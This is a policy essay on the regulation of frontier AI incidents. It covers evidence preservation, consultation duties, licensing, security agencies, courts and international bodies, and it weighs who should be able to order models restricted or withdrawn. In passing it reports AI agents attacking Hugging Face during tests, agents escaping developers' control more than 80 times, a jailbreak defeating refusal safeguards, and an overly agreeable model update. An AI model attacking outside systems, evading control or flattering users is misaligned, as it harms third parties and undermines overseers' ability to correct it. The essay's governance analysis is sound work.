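A quick fix can destroy evidence about what went wrong, but the developer can often prevent this by saving a copy of the model and its logs first. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that a company use the first six hours to secure its logs, record which versions of the model and tests were involved, and document every prompt and output. The company would also pause access to the affected part of the model where possible.

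This need not delay a restriction, because neither adding a filter nor withdrawing a model requires the developer to delete anything.

Preserved evidence helped OpenAI discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and learned that both companies might be investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had wiped the account without saving the files, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

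Anthropic needed both the models and the transcripts to revise its diagnosis. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw, which they could not have done with only a written summary. Stronger evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous.

Saved copies create their own risks, because logs can contain customers' private conversations and a thief could steal a dangerous model. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and cut off researchers' access to it. A law could require similar protection and set a date by which the developer must delete customer data that investigators no longer need.

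Stopping agents that are still attacking someone can erase whatever their machines held in memory. The developer should stop them anyway, then save what remains. Once a model is offline, destroying its last copy is rarely urgent, so it can almost always wait for the regulator.

### Regulators without the staff or expertise

An understaffed regulator takes longer to reply and gives worse advice. The FDA's backlog of recalls and the NRC's loss of experienced staff suggest that this could easily happen with AI regulators. One remedy is a deadline after which the company may go ahead without a reply. That limits how long a useless consultation can delay a fix, but a bad fix can then go through because an overstretched regulator didn't reply in time.

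Outside experts could fill some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies could call on pre-vetted experts from government or independent organisations. Xiyue would have the experts establish what happened and leave officials to decide what risks and costs the public should bear.

Even good experts can't answer every question overnight. Anthropic's first agreement with METR to investigate its incidents runs for eight weeks. An expert consulted on a Friday evening would do better to answer narrower questions, such as whether the proposed filter catches obvious rewordings or whether a hospital needs warning before uploads stop working.

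Preparation would also shorten the consultation. *AI Security Priorities* ranks frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness. If the regulator had already read the developer's playbook, it would only need to check whether the incident fitted it. Automatic restrictions need this advance review most. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the system cuts off all but a few essential customers once users mark more than 3 percent of responses as unsatisfactory. A regulator could question that threshold months beforehand.

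### Would companies stop looking for faults?

Companies might search less thoroughly for problems if every discovery led to a burdensome consultation. Anthropic reviewed its old tests voluntarily, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, then criticised Anthropic because the earliest case it had disclosed had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The criticism was reasonable, but a company that never reviewed its tests would have avoided it.

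The best response is to require companies to look for faults. A law could require regular reviews of logs and let outside testers check the systems, so that ignorance of a fault would itself be a breach. It could also set lower penalties for problems that a company finds and reports. Neither measure would completely remove the incentive to avoid finding faults, because a company could still search badly.

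A duty to consult also burdens those who fix a problem but not those who do nothing. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Two language models classified the incidents, and the sample excludes cases in which someone acted early enough to prevent harm. It also provides little evidence about unnecessary shutdowns. Still, the finding suggests that a law that only slowed corrective action would address the wrong problem.

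Freedom to act isn't enough either, because people may not use it. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Passengers went past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later. A duty to notify could cover decisions to do nothing, so that an AI developer that confirmed a serious fault but left the model alone would have to tell the regulator why. Such a duty would have required OpenAI to explain its decision of 27 June, if the law also covered tests.

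Companies could also avoid consultation by describing a safety fix as a routine update. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. A duty to consult should therefore depend on how much a change could affect the model's behaviour, whatever the company's reason for making it.

### Liability after a consultation

If a company has to wait for a regulator's approval, it could be less liable for harm that happens in the meantime, as the US cases on drug labels suggest. On the Friday evening, waiting would still cost the public $600,000 an hour, but the company might expect to pay little of that and so have less reason to press for a quick answer. The Record reported that the July incidents had already raised questions about liability, so lawmakers would do well to state in any new duty who is liable for harm during the wait.

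A duty to consult could make companies defer too much to the regulator. If a company rejected the regulator's advice and people got hurt, the victims' lawyers would show the advice to a jury. A cautious company would therefore follow almost any comment, and consultation would start to work like prior consent. This pressure is useful when the regulator is right, but it would also lead companies to follow mistaken objections made in a hurry.

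To reduce this pressure, the regulator could mark which comments it considers essential, and the company could record why it rejected any of them. A court could then judge the decision by what both sides knew at the time.

### Matching the duty to the action

These arguments support different duties for different steps. The table applies the arguments to O'Brien and colleagues' five kinds of corrective action. Each comment in the middle column would have a deadline, and the emergency exception would still apply.

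| Kind of action | At once, with notice | After the regulator comments | Restoring what the developer restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account or group; temporarily limiting access to approved customers | Making an approved list permanent | Notice for a few accounts; comments before reopening to everyone |
| Limits on frequency | Lowering caps on prompts or calls to other software | Permanent caps that would break essential services | Comments first if higher caps would make agents more capable |
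| Limits on capabilities | Adding a filter; switching off uploads or fine-tuning | Retraining to remove a dangerous skill | Comments before loosening a filter; consent if it guards against mass harm |
| Limits on uses | Cutting off the web or other tools | Banning a whole field of use; replacing the model with a narrower one | Comments first |
| Shutdown | Temporary withdrawal; cutting power | Permanent retirement; destroying the model | Consent if the model posed a serious danger |

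Rolling back to an earlier version should count as an immediate action if the regulator has already reviewed that version. For routine account bans, a monthly summary would be enough notice, since a separate report on each ban would overwhelm the regulator with paperwork.

The immediate steps work best when they are narrow. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2024 Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after finding a fault, and didn't need to withdraw the whole model. Permanent retirement is already slow enough to allow for comments. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI notifies customers by email before it retires a model. The regulator could comment during the same notice period.

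Requiring the regulator's consent makes most sense for returning a dangerous model to service, though waiting still hurts its users, as Fable 5's customers found in June. The regulator should therefore publish what the developer has to show and decide by a fixed date, much as the FDA has 30 days to object to some drug changes. If the regulator needs longer, it should have to explain why in writing.

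Perez examined forty AI laws and other governance documents and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume. OpenAI now plans to define in advance who in the company can approve restoring a system after an incident like July's. For the most dangerous models, a law could also require the regulator's approval.

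## Who should be able to require corrective action?

The best candidate is a specialist regulator with statutory power that must defend its orders in court within days. The United States had no such regulator as of early December 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the Fable 5 shutdown showed that the government could stop a frontier model, but left open who should make that decision and on what evidence. Since then, the White House has collected voluntary promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry, and California has sued OpenAI. The European Commission can already require a recall but has not done so.

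### What the job requires

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four qualities that a government body needs if developers are to send it sensitive safety information: the ability to protect secrets, the expertise to understand what it receives, the resources and legal authority to respond, and impartiality. A body that orders corrections needs all four. It must also act quickly, be accountable for its mistakes, and have legal authority over whoever runs the model.

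None of the six main candidates has every quality:

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Highest | Minutes to hours | Low, because it loses revenue | Mainly to owners and customers | Its hosted models, everywhere |
| A specialist licensing regulator | High if it can hire | Hours if someone is on call | Depends on how it gets its leaders and money | Legislature and courts | Its own market |
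| A security or trade agency | High on cyberattacks and weapons | Hours | Low, because it serves the government of the day | Weak if its reasons are secret | Often worldwide |
| A consumer or product regulator | Low on frontier models | Months | Varies | Legislature and courts | Companies that sell in its market |
| Courts | Low without expert witnesses | Days for an emergency order, years for a verdict | High | Published reasons and appeals | The parties to the case |
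| An international body | Could be high | Slow if members must agree | High from any one country | Weak | Countries that join |

### The developer alone

A developer knows its model better than anyone and can restrict it within minutes. OpenAI began correcting its overly agreeable GPT-4o update on the night it recognised the problem, and no outside body could have moved much faster. But developers also have a reason to do too little, because they fear losing customers to competitors.

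Competitors could reduce that pressure by agreeing to stop together. Under the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement.

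Developers do not seem to have adopted the full scheme. After the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic separately paused some of their work and decided when to resume. Competition law is one obstacle. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who share even safety information directly risk an antitrust investigation, so they need a neutral go-between. He says the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, already plays that role. An agreement to withdraw products at the same time would probably be harder to defend than an exchange of information. A law requiring the pause would remove most of the legal risk, but developers would no longer decide for themselves.

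### The White House Accord

US federal policy in late 2026 still relied mostly on developers. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

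- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others

On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by that date.

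The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not specify a testing method. Two auditors could therefore run different tests on similar models and reach different conclusions. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault, the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company repairs it, but nobody outside the company can require the repair.

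The government may still change course. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump announced the group on 4 October, so the report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

### What outside assessors can do

Some developers have given outsiders more access than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

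OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each examines an agreed area and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict what the bank does. If METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model, it could tell the company and then the public, but Anthropic could still refuse. Publicity might persuade the company, but it would work less well if the problem were a jailbreak, because the details would have to stay secret.

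Assessors would be more useful if they could also send an unredacted warning to a regulator with the power to act. The regulator would then have evidence independent of the developer. The FAA lacked such evidence when it relied on Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX.

### A specialist regulator that issues licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes an early and influential case for licensing. Developers would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They would keep the release licence only while they met safety standards. A regulator that can revoke this licence can force a model off the market, so licensing also gives it the power to order corrective action. The paper says licensing would be justified only for the most dangerous AI and could have been excessive for the models of 2023.

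*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure based on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Developers would need authorisation before any training run above a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures the developer had to continue afterwards.

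A regulator with that document would know a lot about the model before an emergency. In the Friday evening case, it could check which tests supported the claim that the model refuses to help make toxic chemicals, and whether any of those tests used uploaded documents. The officials who acted against Fable 5 did not have this knowledge beforehand. *Check Before Launch*, by Third Way, a centre-left think tank that supports mandatory vetting, says the warning about the jailbreak went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

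Congress has not adopted licensing, despite some unlikely supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators in 2023 for an agency that would license advanced AI. According to the advocacy group Encode, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that developers might have to prove new models safe "just like an FDA drug". The executive order that Trump signed the next month set up a voluntary framework instead. Amodei's proposal from that same month is closer to Altman's, and Axios notes that it would let the government reverse a release as well as block one.

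The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than licensing. *Reason* magazine reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban wouldn't settle who should decide what to do about a fault in a model that remained legal, although the new department could take on that job. The bill had not become law by early December.

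### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing have good arguments, and Anderljung and colleagues concede several of them.

Ball's main concern is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve particular interests instead of the public. Regulators often defer to the companies they oversee because the companies understand the technology better. But Ball also worries about everyone else AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. If one agency can stop any model, all of them will lobby it. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to check every answer that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

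Licences can also keep out new competitors. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over hundreds of millions of users, which a start-up or university cannot do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies and impede useful safety research. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would considerably damage competition and probably add little security.

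The technical standards are weak too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), as summarised in the Stanford brief, points out that a term like "dangerous capabilities" needs a definition. An agency would need months or years to write tests that developers could pass or fail. The July 2026 incidents, in which the tests let agents attack outsiders, suggest that this was still a problem three years after the first proposals.

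Finally, a licensing agency could punish a company for its politics. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers this risk especially high for AI because models produce speech. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to take this concern seriously.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to requiring permission before a model is released than to a power to order corrections afterwards. That power would cost a start-up almost nothing if the regulator never used it against the company. Congress could limit the power to cases of severe physical harm, major cyberattacks and loss of control, which would leave lawyers and publishers with little reason to lobby the agency. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they regulated, and rotating staff between roles.

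The weak standards remain a problem, because a regulator that orders a withdrawal also has to explain what is dangerous. But its task is easier than a licensing agency's, since it can examine one known fault instead of trying to show that a model is safe in every use.

A lack of funding is harder to fix. Ball points out that BIS, the agency that later issued the Fable 5 order, was underfunded and had outdated computers even though both parties supported its work on chip exports. Congress could underfund an AI regulator in the same way.

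He would instead let the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over what their users do. A developer that lost its certificate would presumably lose this protection, which gives developers a strong reason to fix faults. But a developer could leave its model online during a dispute, so private certification would not replace a power to order corrective action in an emergency.

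Ball's advice to regulate companies instead of individual models would help either system. Developers update models almost weekly, so an order naming one version could be out of date within days. An order to the company could cover every version with the same fault.

### A security or trade agency

Security agencies may know things nobody else does, such as that a foreign intelligence service is already using a jailbreak. They also have staff on duty at night. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the strongest argument for letting such an agency act first. If a jailbreak could give foreign attackers a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and argue about the technical merits later.

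Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, shows how a law could organise this. Ortega, of Apollo Research, published the proposal in March 2025, borrowing from US rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat.
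2. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
3. Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the causes, with access to the system and documents. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

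The definition of an incident is the most useful part. In the Friday evening case, the developer would probably claim in its document that the model cannot help a novice make toxic chemicals. The jailbreak weakens that claim, so the developer would have to report it by Saturday evening even though nobody had been harmed. California's law would not require a report, and the EU's might not require one for weeks.

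A developer could avoid reports by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document before release and require broad claims, such as "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". The proposal leaves open how to treat open-weight models. It also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to most of what happened in July 2026. It does not clearly let the agency withdraw a model during an emergency, since the power to impose changes comes later.

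The California and New York laws that followed mostly allow longer than 24 hours. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that comes closer to a true power to order corrective action (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, their AI Kill Switch Act could let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, order frontier developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The writer doubts that such switches would solve the problem. They would not stop copies of an open-weight model, for example, or an agent already running on someone else's computers.

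The main objection to giving security agencies this power is that outsiders cannot check their decisions. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered. The export order against Fable 5 had similar faults. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and that the private negotiations over Fable 5 gave the next company no guidance. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the lack of due process and calls federal legislation urgent, but takes no position on whether the jailbreak justified the order.

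The rule an agency applies rarely has to stay secret. Supporters can reply that the evidence sometimes does, but a judge with a security clearance can read it. A security agency could therefore have the power to stop a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless the specialist regulator confirmed it.

### Consumer regulators

Consumer regulators can act without a new law. The FTC can investigate companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

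Consumer law is poorly suited to emergencies because the strength of a case depends partly on what the developer said about its model, not just on how dangerous the model is. The FTC would have a good case against a developer that called a weak safeguard impenetrable, and a weaker one against a developer that admitted the weakness, even if both models were equally dangerous. Its investigations are also too slow for an emergency, since they take far longer than a weekend.

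The FTC may be better placed to enforce promises. If a company publicly commits to hiring an outside auditor under the White House accord and never does, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception. Existing agencies also know their industries. Guha and colleagues warn that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict those agencies' work, so a new law would need to specify which agency leads when, for example, a model inside a medical device fails.

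### Courts and the California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading the public and developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices.

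California's complaint against OpenAI says the company reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court had ruled on the suit's claims when IBTimes UK reported them in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

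California also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, though, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

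A judge does not depend on OpenAI or the President, both sides can challenge the evidence in court, and the public can read the decision. The main drawback of going to court is delay, as when California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but only if someone brings them a case with enough evidence, and few judges could tell a narrow jailbreak from a serious one without help.

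Separate lawsuits can also lead to different rules. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT to children and adults. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. One judge might require OpenAI to monitor conversations more closely, while another might limit monitoring to protect privacy. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing a regulator's orders than to replacing the regulator.

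### An international body

A model can have users in nearly every country, and an international body could in theory consider all of them. Such a body would also be less likely than a national government to favour a local company or punish a political opponent.

A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that such a body could not control the development of advanced AI because dozens of countries take part, the knowledge is public and companies sell the computing power. Countries also have their own interests to protect, and checking whether they comply would be difficult.

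These objections are weaker for the withdrawal of a hosted model, because anyone with an account can check whether a public service is still available, while inspectors might struggle to find a secret training run. Governments would still be reluctant to let foreigners shut down an important domestic company's product. A more realistic international body would pass on warnings, help regulators compare evidence and keep a list of contacts who can be reached at night, while each country kept its own power to order corrective action.

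### When one country's order reaches everyone

Without an international body, the country where a developer is based has far more power than other countries. The US order against Fable 5 cut off users around the world, and no foreign government had a say. One argument for such reach is that blocking only domestic users would offer little protection, because an attacker in one country can use a model to break into a hospital in another.

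A worldwide withdrawal also takes the model from hospitals and security teams in other countries, where people cannot vote out the officials responsible. If such withdrawals happened often, foreign governments would have good reason to rely on other suppliers or on open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

A law could reduce this problem by making local orders the default. A developer can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection and billing address, but it cannot quickly establish their nationality, as Anthropic found in June. An official who wanted a worldwide withdrawal would have to explain why a local one would fail, exempt essential foreign users where that was safe, and warn other countries' regulators, if necessary at the same time as notifying the developer.

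### When two regulators disagree

Many conflicts between regulators are easy to resolve. If one country demands a filter and another demands withdrawal, the developer can offer the filtered model in the first country and withdraw it from the second. Conflicts are difficult when obeying one regulator means disobeying another.

Such a conflict could arise over access to a model's weights, which the European Commission can demand when it evaluates the model. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 says that access to the weights, unlike ordinary use of a chatbot, probably counts as releasing technology. If the US required a licence for the same model, the developer could be fined in Europe for refusing access and prosecuted in the US for granting it.

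If the Commission ordered a change to a model that US security agencies rely on, the developer might first need US permission under the June national security memorandum. The developer could keep a separate version for the US government, but it would then have to maintain both, and the US version might still have the fault.

Regulators could settle some of this in advance. For example, they could agree that European evaluators may inspect weights on a secure computer in the United States under an existing licence. They could also agree that during a dispute the developer should apply whichever reversible restriction is stricter, for a few days at most, while the regulators negotiate. This would not work if one government considered the model essential to its defence.

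Conflicts can also arise within a country. Ropes & Gray notes that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation. A federal law that created a power to order corrective action would have to specify whether states could still impose their own.

### Safeguards on the power

Whoever holds the power will sometimes use it wrongly. These are the main safeguards, each with a cost:

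| Safeguard | Mistake it guards against | Main cost | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Arbitrary or political orders | Reasons may reveal the jailbreak | Give details to the developer in confidence and publish them after the fix |
| A standard of evidence | Orders based on rumour | Proof may come too late | Ask for less evidence for short, reversible restrictions |
| Time limits | Temporary orders that never end | A dangerous model could return by default | Allow renewal with new reasons and better evidence |
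| Quick appeal | Legal errors and excessive orders | Judges have little time to learn the facts | Give the court its own technical experts |
| Separate bodies for withdrawal and return | Officials who defend their own mistakes | The second body has to learn the case | Give it the evidence from the first day |

In June, Anthropic would have known what to fix if officials had given it even one page of written reasons on the Friday night, naming the capability that worried them and the result that would satisfy them. The letter to Anthropic was confidential, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. After Fable 5 returned, the Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make a model safe enough.

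A regulator that requires corrective action should also give reasons for its choice of remedy. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that the government should use narrower remedies before a global shutdown, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. It also recommends strong confidentiality for companies that report serious jailbreaks, because they will report less if reporting exposes their secrets.

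The standard of evidence should rise with time. On the first night, a credible demonstration that a safeguard has failed may be the only evidence available, and it should be enough to justify switching off one feature. After two weeks, the regulator has had time to run tests, so it should have to show that the model gives attackers serious help they could not easily get elsewhere. Independent assessors could supply some of that evidence, which would make it harder for an official to favour a friendly company.

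Of the five safeguards, a time limit is the easiest to justify because it doesn't delay the first order. It also strengthens the others, since an official renewing an order needs fresh reasons and evidence. An appeal is much less useful if it takes longer than the shutdown, as Legion LegalTech's lawsuit would have. A court could hear an appeal within three working days and leave the restriction in place until it decided.

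Having one body order a model's withdrawal and another decide on its return has the least certain benefit. An agency may be slow to admit that it overreacted in shutting down a popular model, or that a model it approved is dangerous. A second body would have less reason to defend those decisions. But if both bodies had to agree to a return, either could block it, and Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies in June. The agency that ordered the withdrawal should therefore give evidence on whether the model is safe to restore, and the second body should make the decision alone by a fixed date.
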